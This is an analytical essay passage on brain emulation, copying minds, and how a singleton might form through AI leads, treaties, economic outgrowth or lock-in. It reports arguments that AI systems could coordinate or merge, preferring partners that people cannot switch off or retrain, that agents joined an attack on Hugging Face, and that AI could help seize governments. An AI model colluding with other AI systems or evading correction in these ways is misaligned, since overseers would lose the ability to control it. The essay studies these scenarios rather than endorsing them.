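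People can easily mistake a brain model for an upload. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could have moved the body, since the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's chief executive concedes that the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. The virtual fly also can't fly, and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "still very much a work-in-progress".

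Two weeks later, other researchers used a neural network based on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the result as a worm's brain in a fly's body. Worms have no legs, so lifelike walking is poor evidence that a model works like the brain it came from. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on definitions and tests before anybody claims another upload.

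Computing power is a smaller obstacle to simulating a human brain than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes 15–30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed no more, a human brain would fit in the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips, though moving data between them fast enough would be difficult. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a simulation of almost ten million neurons of mouse cortex on a Japanese supercomputer. But its builders used databases of cell types and typical connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

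The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) says that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years, and a human one in a few decades. Such forecasts have often been wrong in both directions. The data set that Crick called impossible now exists, while several goals of the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent's brain, proved harder than expected, according to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025). In the newest large project, Stanford scientists will spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, amid doubts about its feasibility and usefulness, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model could predict brain activity well and still be only a simulation.

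### Copying and editing minds

Once a human emulation works, copying it takes no further science, because a computer can copy it like any other file. Copying is the capability most likely to upset incomes and elections, and it would arrive on the same day as the first upload, so people would not see it improve gradually over years and have time to expect it.

Editing emulations would take longer to achieve than copying them. Engineers can copy an emulation without understanding it, but to remove its fear of flying, they have to know which of its trillions of connections produce the fear and what else those connections do. But experiments on software aren't limited by the speed of a body. If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a brain, researchers could watch ten years of an edited person's life in less than four days. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) promises uploads that are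 editable and faster than real time, partly on the grounds that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. The announcement is marketing, however, and simulating a mammal's brain even at normal speed still strains today's hardware.

Law and the need for public consent could cause most of the remaining delay. A researcher might make a hundred copies of a volunteer, edit each one differently and delete the 99 that turned out badly. If the copies are conscious, the experiment would have killed 99 people. A careful ethics committee would forbid such experiments, and without them engineers would learn to edit minds much more slowly.

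### Which would come first?

Critics who expect faster progress think Amodei underestimates superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter asks how anyone can be confident that his bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI could apply more thought to each one than civilisation has ever applied to anything. Another suggests that robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and molecule-sized machines by much more. On the most extreme version of this view, every technology discussed here would arrive within days or months of superintelligence.

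Amodei rejects that version, and the trial of the ageing drug suggests why he is right about some of these capabilities. A superintelligent AI might design the correct drug on its first attempt, but people would have no good reason to believe the drug worked until patients had lived longer. They might take it anyway if the AI had been right about everything else. The delay would then depend on how much people trusted AI, which could change faster than a trial could show longer lives. Even the boldest forecast in the discussion, that energy production will rise more than ten-billion-fold, puts that rise about eight years after AI overtakes the best human experts.

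If biology does set the pace, the likeliest order is roughly this:

1. Better drugs for mood and attention come first, perhaps during the takeoff, because researchers see the effects within weeks.
2. Treatments that reverse some of the damage of ageing follow, along with implants for healthy people, after years of safety trials.
3. Genetically enhanced adults appear at least two decades after the first enhanced embryos.
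4. Human emulation arrives once researchers can infer what neurons do from their structure. Copying comes with it, and reliable editing some time later.
5. Proof that people can live to 150 comes last, even if the treatment that makes it possible was among the first.

Emulation's place on the list is the least certain. It could come before the genetic route, since robots can do most of the mapping in parallel, or it could prove impossible if minds depend on details that are destroyed in preserving the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking during the development of superintelligence. If the Allen Institute's estimate of a "few decades" is right, they would arrive too late for that unless the takeoff was very slow.

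The likely arrival dates of these capabilities are a serious problem for the scenario. Amodei expects longer lives, sharper minds and better moods within 5 to 10 years of AI passing his threshold, though he thinks uploading will probably take longer. If AI passed that threshold in 2040, most of these would exist by 2050, before the middle stage begins in 2055. If human emulation took 40 years from now, it would arrive in 2066, only 11 years into that stage. Technical difficulty alone could plausibly delay a few of these capabilities until 2150, but probably not all of them, so the scenario also needs people to hold some back deliberately.

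### Enhancement without uploading

Many people would welcome some of these capabilities and refuse others. One such position is bounded transhumanism, which stops short of uploading. Amodei's essay is close to this position. He wants people to control their own biology and doesn't object to uploading in principle, but he avoids discussing uploaded minds, partly because they make the subject sound like science fiction. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he adds that the changes he describes are probably close to the fastest society can absorb.

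There are better reasons for drawing the line at uploading. A person can stop taking a drug, and a surgeon can often switch off an implant, but uploading that requires slicing the brain can't be reversed. An enhanced person is also clearly alive and the same person, at least if the changes are small. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, or whether it would be the person who died or a new one with that person's memories. Emulations could also multiply overnight, which would threaten elections and a basic income in a way that enhanced people don't.

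A stricter position would allow only what some people already have naturally. It would let everyone be as cheerful as the most cheerful people alive today, or as healthy at 90 as the healthiest 90-year-olds. This limit is easy to explain, but it would exclude the 150-year lifespan Amodei discusses, and many people would struggle to say why the current record should be a limit.

Both lines could also shift gradually. Suppose an implant takes over 1% of the brain's work after a stroke, and later models take over 10% and then half. Each step looks like ordinary medicine, yet a patient who accepted all of them would be partly an emulation. The rule against uploading would be hardest on the dying, whose only alternative to death would be an uncertain copy. A compromise might be to chemically preserve a dying person's brain without scanning it, since researchers can scan preserved tissue later.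 A later generation could then decide what to do with the brain, provided that today's methods preserve whatever makes it that person's.

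## Could a gradual transition end in a singleton?

The best-known argument that AI will produce a singleton assumes a fast takeoff. Sotala (2016) explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI in such a takeoff would soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination".

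Suppose two projects are six months apart, and AI takes one month to go from human level to far superhuman. The leader has a superintelligent system for five months before its rival's system reaches human level. It could use that time to sabotage the rival's computers or develop weapons nobody else can match. If the transition takes ten years instead, a six-month lead matters less, because the rival has years to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff and find allies. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes a common view that progress in a slow takeoff will spread through trade and theft, and that coalitions will form against whoever is ahead, but he argues that a slow takeoff might produce a dominant power anyway.

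### What a lead is worth

A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival.

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

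Kokotajlo made a similar argument. He thought that a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough for dominance since the Industrial Revolution. If a slow takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had wrongly assumed a one-year lead would stay a one-year lead as progress accelerated. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so they need a year to reach its current level. If public discoveries then make everyone four times as fast, the rivals need only three months. According to the table, a three-month lead when capability doubles every three months is worth no more than a one-year lead when it doubles every year. To get the 16-fold advantage,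 the leader would need 400 secrets.

A gradual transition could end in a singleton if the leader made most of the discoveries itself and kept them secret. Secrets might leak more slowly than AI improves, because spying and staff turnover depend on people. Kokotajlo thinks a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

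Countries are more plausible candidates for a singleton than companies, because their leads tend to be longer. Amodei thinks America usually leads China by at most about 6 to 12 months. If America kept that lead while capability doubled every three months, its AI would be 4 to 16 times as capable as China's. Christiano, who is generally sceptical of sudden dominance, agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo adds that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if AI could help it take over the government through lobbying.

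### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the possibility that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because output pays for more machines to do the work. If growth rates stay constant and equal, a country with 60% of world output keeps 60%. But suppose each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, and that country starts at 6% a year while the rest of the world together starts at 4%. If they don't trade or share technology, the leader has 69% of world output after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half.

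The leader must start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that share above 50%, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Leaving the world market would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country that expected its economy to double every year might accept a temporary loss.

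The strongest objection is that latecomers can copy, as China and Japan did in the 20th century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to German factories, which would then build robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader replies that theft would get much harder once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets.

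Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to do this. A company with $1 trillion of automated factories that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But its government would have to let this happen, and Forethought originally estimated that such capital would take about a year to double.

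One country could pull ahead even if growth didn't accelerate. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 12% a year while the others grew at 10%, it would have about 65% after the 95 years of the scenario's middle stage. It would have to keep the others from catching up for three generations, which no leading economy has managed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the country could make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system while it was ahead.

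### A treaty that hardens into an authority

Governments could create a singleton by agreement, perhaps without intending to. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, begins with a deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the two countries would control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. They would then raise the permitted level of AI capability together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people.

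The plan assumes that such a deal can't last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project also expects that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of the chips, which a cheating government could use to build superintelligence in a little over a decade. As better software reduced the hardware needed, the inspectors would need access to ever smaller computers in more and more countries, and the power to punish anyone who refused. The inspectors would become part of a singleton only when no member could leave the deal and rearm.

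In Plan A, people instead hand what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to AI around 2040, once they are very confident that AI systems are aligned. AI would have the final say over nuclear weapons and would block coups, while presidents and parliaments would still make policy. If the AI systems acted together and nobody could overrule them, this would come close to the barely noticeable machine singleton that Bostrom describes.

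The plan faces political and technical objections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China's Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, which would make it hard for the Party to accept American inspectors. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter asks what would happen if both governments learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could use it in secret, and chip inspections wouldn't detect it.

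Actual agreements are far more modest. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue, but neither can inspect or punish anyone. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to the AI incident hotline and to a dialogue that would meet by November. They didn't clearly agree on its name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording.

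The White House did not say when the hotline would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

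The two countries have announced nothing that would let either one enter the other's data centres or stop its training runs. Even with inspections, they would be a long way from a singleton. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missile bases for years under New START, and both remained fully independent.

### AI systems that merge, and rules that spread

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggests in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems might unite much more easily than people do. An AI with precise goals could represent them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Two such systems could build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their scores.

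Suppose two AI systems each control half the world's resources, and a war between them would destroy 30% of those resources and leave the rest to the winner. With even odds of winning, each would expect to end up with 35% on average. Both would do better by merging into a successor system over which each had half the influence. Human governments can gain from similar bargains, but a government that disarms can't be sure the other will keep its word. AI systems might solve this problem by inspecting each other's code and supervising the successor's construction together. If every powerful system joined, the result would be a singleton formed without conquest.

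Human control would make such a bargain harder to reach. If people could switch off or retrain one of the two systems, they could undo the bargain, so the other system would prefer a partner nobody could correct. Dai therefore thinks AI that obeys people might be at a competitive disadvantage. He also doubts that human property would be safe under shared laws, because AI systems that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

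Nobody knows whether real systems could do this. Today's models have no separate component that stores their goals, so it isn't clear what they would combine or how they would check the result. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. This suggests agents can coordinate on a task, but agents built with one company's models are much more alike than the AI systems of rival governments.

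In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai describes a route to a singleton that doesn't require utility functions. Companies stop growing partly because people are hard to coordinate. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mislead each other, and 100 employees form 4,950. Copies of one AI that all served the same person would have no conflicting interests, so a company staffed by them could keep growing. A government might put its country's whole economy under one AI and outcompete countries that refused. Dai may underestimate the difficulty of coordinating the copies, since one running a port and one running a hospital would still have different information and need the same electricity.

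The self-enforcing moral code described earlier could also unite the world without a government or a merger. Suppose following a common code costs a country 5% of its income, trade with the whole world is worth 10%, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. Once three quarters of the world economy has joined, a member gains 7.5% from trade, or 2.5% after the cost of the code, and an outsider gains the same 2.5% from trading with the remaining quarter. Beyond that point, every remaining country does better by joining. Getting to three quarters is difficult because the early members lose money. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that forms because all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, but that seems less likely than agreement on a few rules.

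### People or AI in charge

Most of these routes could end with either people or AI in charge. An authority that grew out of a treaty would start under human control, because governments would appoint the inspectors and write the rules. A merger of AI systems would probably leave people out. A country that outgrew the others would be under human control only if its citizens still controlled their government. If a small group had first used obedient AI to seize power there, people would run the singleton, but almost nobody outside the group could correct them.

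Bostrom also mentions a "transcending upload", an uploaded mind enhanced until it is superintelligent. It would begin as a person, but after enough changes it might have little in common with one. Plan A's division of powers is also a mixed case. People would make nearly all everyday decisions, but they could not take the weapons back from the AI if it turned out to be wrong.

A slow takeoff makes a human-run singleton more likely at first, because people would still be in charge when they negotiated it. Control could later pass to AI through gradual disempowerment, without any change to the singleton's constitution.

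### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. One of his reasons is that political organisation has grown in scale over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also to regional alliances and international institutions. If this growth continues, it ends with a single order for the whole world.

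Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could also make a singleton more likely by helping a central authority detect threats and enforce its decisions. People might come to want such an authority if the dangers of a divided world became more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war. Bostrom acknowledges opposing forces, such as cryptography, which makes central control harder, and resistance from people who think a singleton would be too dangerous.

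The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. States also grew partly to defend themselves against other states, and a world government would have no other states to defend against. The arguments from technology and common danger seem stronger, though they don't establish when a singleton would form. The hypothesis doesn't specify a date either, so it could be true even if the world were still divided in 2150.

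### What could keep the world divided

Nuclear weapons protect weaker powers from stronger ones. If a first strike destroyed 95% of a rival's 300 warheads, the remaining 15 could still destroy several cities. The experts whom the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed think AI is unlikely to make an attacker nearly certain of success, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. They say AI can't help missiles reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, although a cyberattack might cut the bunker off from its weapons. Deterrence works best against sudden conquest. It doesn't prevent countries from forming a singleton by treaty, and a country that had outgrown its rivals a hundredfold might eventually build defences that made their missiles useless.

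Specialisation could also keep power divided. Beren Millidge expects a slow takeoff to produce a huge variety of AI systems, each adapted to its own economic niche, like bacteria. Large training runs currently favour a few big companies, but cheaper chips help smaller ones compete, and the human brain shows that intelligence can run on very little energy. Millidge considers this diversity dangerous and would prefer a single aligned system. But one owner could control many specialised systems, as a state commands an army, a tax office and a weather service.

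Distance would be a serious obstacle to a singleton only far from Earth. A signal can cross the Earth in about a tenth of a second, but news of a war in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. If defence is easier than attack in space, each star system could govern itself. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way round the problem of distance. Every probe that left the solar system would carry an AI strong enough to enforce a short list of universal rules where it landed, and later probes would have to carry copies of that AI. People would have to agree on the rules before the first probes left. The paper leans against the plan unless there are strong guarantees that the enforcers could never exceed their powers.

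An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that a singleton would fall apart from within. People and governments unite when they face a common opponent, and a power that ruled the world would have none. Even if its agencies, armies and cities agreed on ultimate values, they would compete for control and disagree about how to reach their goals. One faction might favour heavy industry and another self-replicating nanotechnology. Each would have to build its system to find out whether it worked, so both would soon have territory and interests to defend.

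The essay adds that values lose their meaning as the world changes, and that mathematics may rule out a perfectly unified mind. Researchers tried to design AI agents that could prove they would cooperate with copies of themselves, but ran into Gödel's and Löb's theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

This is a good argument against a perfectly rational ruler with fixed goals, but Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires much less. Factions within a singleton can keep quarrelling as long as one authority can settle the disputes that threaten the singleton. The theorems limit what can be proved, but people have always cooperated without proving that they would.

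Palladium's political argument is harder to dismiss, because many empires with no serious foreign rival have ended in civil war. Bostrom answers that future surveillance could detect a revolt before it began. That surveillance would have to work extremely well, because a world authority with even a 1% chance of breaking up each year would probably not last a century.

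## What would a singleton change, and would the later capabilities need one?

Independent powers sometimes end up in contests that none of them wants. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet their arsenals had grown to 70,000 warheads by 1986. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), adds that eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Neither side could safely disarm alone. A singleton could order every region to dismantle its weapons, send in inspectors, and perhaps keep a small arsenal of its own in case somebody cheated.

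A singleton could also settle claims to space before anyone left to make them. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival settlers burn up the resources they are racing for. Roughly, settlers who stop to build something lasting lose the next star to settlers who put everything into speed. The race could start early, because the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whoever was most powerful at that moment could keep nearly everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A singleton might choose a fairer rule, but if it chose a bad one, everybody would have to live with it.

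### Selection among minds

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition between uploaded minds could destroy everything people value without any sudden disaster. An upload might first pay a specialist program to do its arithmetic, then another to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, would earn less and gradually be outcompeted. The result could be a rich civilisation, full of machinery cleverer than anything that exists today, in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the minds stay conscious but do only drudgery, because love, jokes and music no longer bring an economic advantage.

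Suppose running a mind costs 50 units of income a year. A mind that works without a break earns 100, so it can pay for one extra copy each year. A mind that spends a third of its time on friends and music earns 67, enough for about a third of a copy. If all the copies behave like their originals, after ten years there are 1,024 minds of the first kind and about 19 of the second.

Art and play might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can grow one, and humour may signal intelligence in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them. Much display in nature serves to attract a mate, which an upload doesn't need in order to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, as a bank today would rather see an applicant's accounts than a Rolex. And some displays are wasteful, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs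 competed by destroying their own wealth.

Preventing tireless minds from arising would be very difficult, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom would instead tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the full range of human interests. In the example, a tax of 33 units a year on the tireless mind would cancel its advantage.

However, a country that imposed this tax would fall behind a neighbour that didn't. Selection would then work on countries instead of individuals, and governments that saw this coming might drop the tax before they lost any ground. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. He claims only that nobody has good reason to be confident that competition won't turn out this way.

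How bad it would be depends partly on whether the minds that enjoy life die out or become a small minority. Bostrom thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because the tireless minds would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who mainly wants human communities to survive might accept that outcome if the majority respected those communities' property.

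### Inventions that could destroy civilisation

Bostrom's other main argument for a singleton compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knew in advance that atomic bombs would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable student could have destroyed a city.

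Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to destroy everything. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

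| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made of household materials | Close surveillance of almost everyone |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Missiles that can wipe out a rival's whole arsenal | An authority that can enforce disarmament |
| Many people each do a little damage for profit | Global warming several times as severe as today's | Rules that every state has to enforce |
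| A useful technology has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution by everyone able to try it |

To show what close surveillance might involve, Bostrom imagines that everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if somebody seems to be building a weapon. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1% of world output.

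Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if, for example, one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. He leaves open whether such a technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. Readers often take this as a recommendation, but a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that his claim is much narrower.

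### The case for waiting until there is a singleton

These ideas suggest an argument for the order of events in the scenario:

1. Mature technology lets small groups do irreparable harm or multiply without limit.
2. Only a single authority can reliably prevent that.
3. So the full set of transhumanist capabilities can be safely open to everyone only in a post-singleton world.

The harm is plausible because the world has so many people. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Making people kinder would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of users it would take for a new weapon to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. The chance that 8,000 users are enough is then about 65%, and halving the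 number of willing people lowers it only to 60%.

But most of the later capabilities wouldn't give anybody a weapon. A drug that doubled the human lifespan or relieved depression might cause political problems, but nobody could use it to destroy a city. The premise applies much better to copying minds, and perhaps to enhancing intelligence, since a cleverer criminal could invent a better weapon. So at most the premise justifies restricting some of the capabilities until a singleton exists.

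Dangerous weapons would also arrive much earlier than 2150. By 2150, even a world without a singleton would have had far-superhuman AI for about a century. Its survival would be some evidence that many powers can manage dangerous technology, although only survivors would be around to observe it.

Defence could make a single authority unnecessary against some weapons. If each person with an engineered virus would infect six others, air filters and vaccines that blocked 85% of infections would bring the number down to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out without anyone having to find the attacker first. Bostrom therefore wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. But he points out that this doesn't solve the problem if attack stays easier than defence even at technological maturity. For example, a city may never be able to survive a nuclear explosion.

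Regulation by many states also has a weakness, which is that every state has to avoid a catastrophic failure. If each of 200 states independently has a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without one, the chance that they all do is only 82%. For a 90% chance that they all get through the 95 years of the middle stage, each state could fail no more than about once in 180,000 years on average.

A singleton would have to watch the same laboratories and the same people, so putting one authority in charge doesn't improve those odds by itself. But it could bring the most careless states up to the standard of the best and stop any state from refusing to take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

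States might achieve this by treaty. Forethought's essay describes agreements that AI would enforce, in which two countries would build all their police and military AI to obey the treaty. Each country would need to check the other's AI, which would require much better methods than exist today for understanding what happens inside a model.

That might still be a world with a singleton, since Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one. But if every arrangement that reliably prevents disaster is a singleton, then the premise that only a singleton can prevent disaster is true by definition, and we learn little from it about how much power anybody needs. It's more useful to ask whether the authority must be supreme in general or only over a few dangerous things. Bostrom's argument about vulnerability supports only the limited kind of authority, since he says the necessary institutions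 needn't be able to make states cooperate on other issues.

### Free copying as the test

Copying emulated minds could cause harm even if everybody meant well. A country can protect its welfare system by making copies share the original's income, but it can't impose that rule on its neighbours.

Suppose the countries that limit copying own 99% of the world's computers and add 10% a year. One country owns the other 1% and refuses to limit copying. It doubles its computers every year, because its minds spend everything they can on hardware for more copies. In less than eight years, it would own more computers than all the others combined.

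The others would probably notice in time. After three years the country would still have only about 6% of the world's computers, and billions of uploads would need chip factories and power stations, which are hard to hide. If the country depended on imported chips, the others could stop selling them. Bostrom similarly argues that governments don't have to watch everyone all the time to control pollution, because a few offenders can escape punishment without causing a catastrophe.

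This would work for as long as only a few countries could make advanced chips. Once any country with enough robots could build its own, the others would have to let the copying continue or use force. They might then want a permanent authority that could close a factory without starting a war. It would need control over large-scale computing, but not over schools, religion or most taxes.

Small-scale crimes would be harder to prevent. Someone could steal a copy of a mind and torture it on a computer at home, and the electricity bill might look normal. A terrorist could make a thousand copies of one skilled accomplice, all of whom trusted each other. Preventing every such crime might require monitoring every powerful computer in the world. A singleton could stop any country from sheltering the criminals, but it would still need this surveillance to catch them.

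Copying therefore supports a limited version of the argument. Rules on large populations of copies would have to cover the whole world. Cooperating states could probably enforce them at first, but enforcement might later require a singleton. Some private abuse would continue under either arrangement unless people accepted surveillance that many would consider worse than the abuse.

### One government and no outsiders

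Suppose humanity is divided equally among ten powers, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity ends up under tyranny. A singleton with the same chance of becoming a tyranny gives the same average, so putting all of humanity under one government doesn't by itself increase the average number of people who end up under tyranny.

A singleton would make it harder to recover from bad government. Bostrom lists several ways that rival states limit the damage. A badly run state falls behind its competitors, or another state invades it. Its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to a neighbour where life is better. None of this would happen in a bad singleton. A world government with the wrong economic policy might not even know it, because it would have no other country to compare itself with.

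MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be more likely than an ordinary person to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, since people like that are more likely to seek so much power. Even a well-meaning dictator wouldn't have to listen to critics. In a democracy, universal surveillance could let an intolerant majority punish harmless eccentrics, and people who thought they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual.

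An attempt to create a singleton by force could also start the very war that a singleton was supposed to prevent.

### How power could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if people had good reason to be unsure about its long-run outcome before then and much less reason afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if either America or China became permanently dominant, the outcome would be much less uncertain from then on, even if the winner later changed its laws.

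Forethought's essay summarises how a dominant government could use AI to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It builds its police and military robots to obey the constitution, and to follow the AI's ruling when the meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check that newer versions haven't changed their goals.

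The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of today's judges, what the American constitution means. Copies would also make the system very hard to destroy by accident. If a government kept five copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and replaced any that failed at the end of the year, it would lose all five in the same year about once in ten billion years. But that assumes the copies fail independently, and a war or a shared flaw could destroy them together.

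Palladium's objection to fixed values is that even a perfectly preserved constitution could stop making sense as the world changed. An AI from 2100 might be unable to apply a rule about "persons" to two uploads that have merged. Somebody could explain the new situation to it, but its ruling might then depend on who explained it. So a constitution could stay in force for a million years without producing the society its authors wanted, while still binding people who would like to repeal it.

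Human rulers might never die, an advantage no tyrant has had before. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload himself in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. The real Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later.

Immortality alone wouldn't guarantee permanent rule, because immortal rulers could change their minds, quarrel or lose an election. In a discussion at Overcoming Bias, a reader quotes Hanson's view that "mere immortality" is far from enough to produce stable values or a takeover, but still thinks today's norms and institutions don't suit people who never die.

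Other late capabilities could make change less likely. A ruler who could edit minds might make his own beliefs immune to evidence. Parents or governments might design children who shared their values. MacAskill points out that a dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens designed never to rebel, who would sincerely say they loved their leader. If moral progress depends partly on young people rejecting their parents' beliefs, even a democracy that designed its children to agree with it might never discover its mistakes.

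The later capabilities could therefore make a singleton both more useful and more dangerous. In the scenario, they may arrive after the singleton has formed, so the first people to run it might never be replaced. A strict term limit could partly replace death as a way of removing rulers, but only if someone else could enforce it.

A ruler doesn't need all these tools at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of ruling forever is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would eventually fall, but it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

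MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variation in how valuable the long-run future could be. Lock-in could also happen in a divided world, because each country could preserve its own regime indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack.

### Designs for a limited singleton

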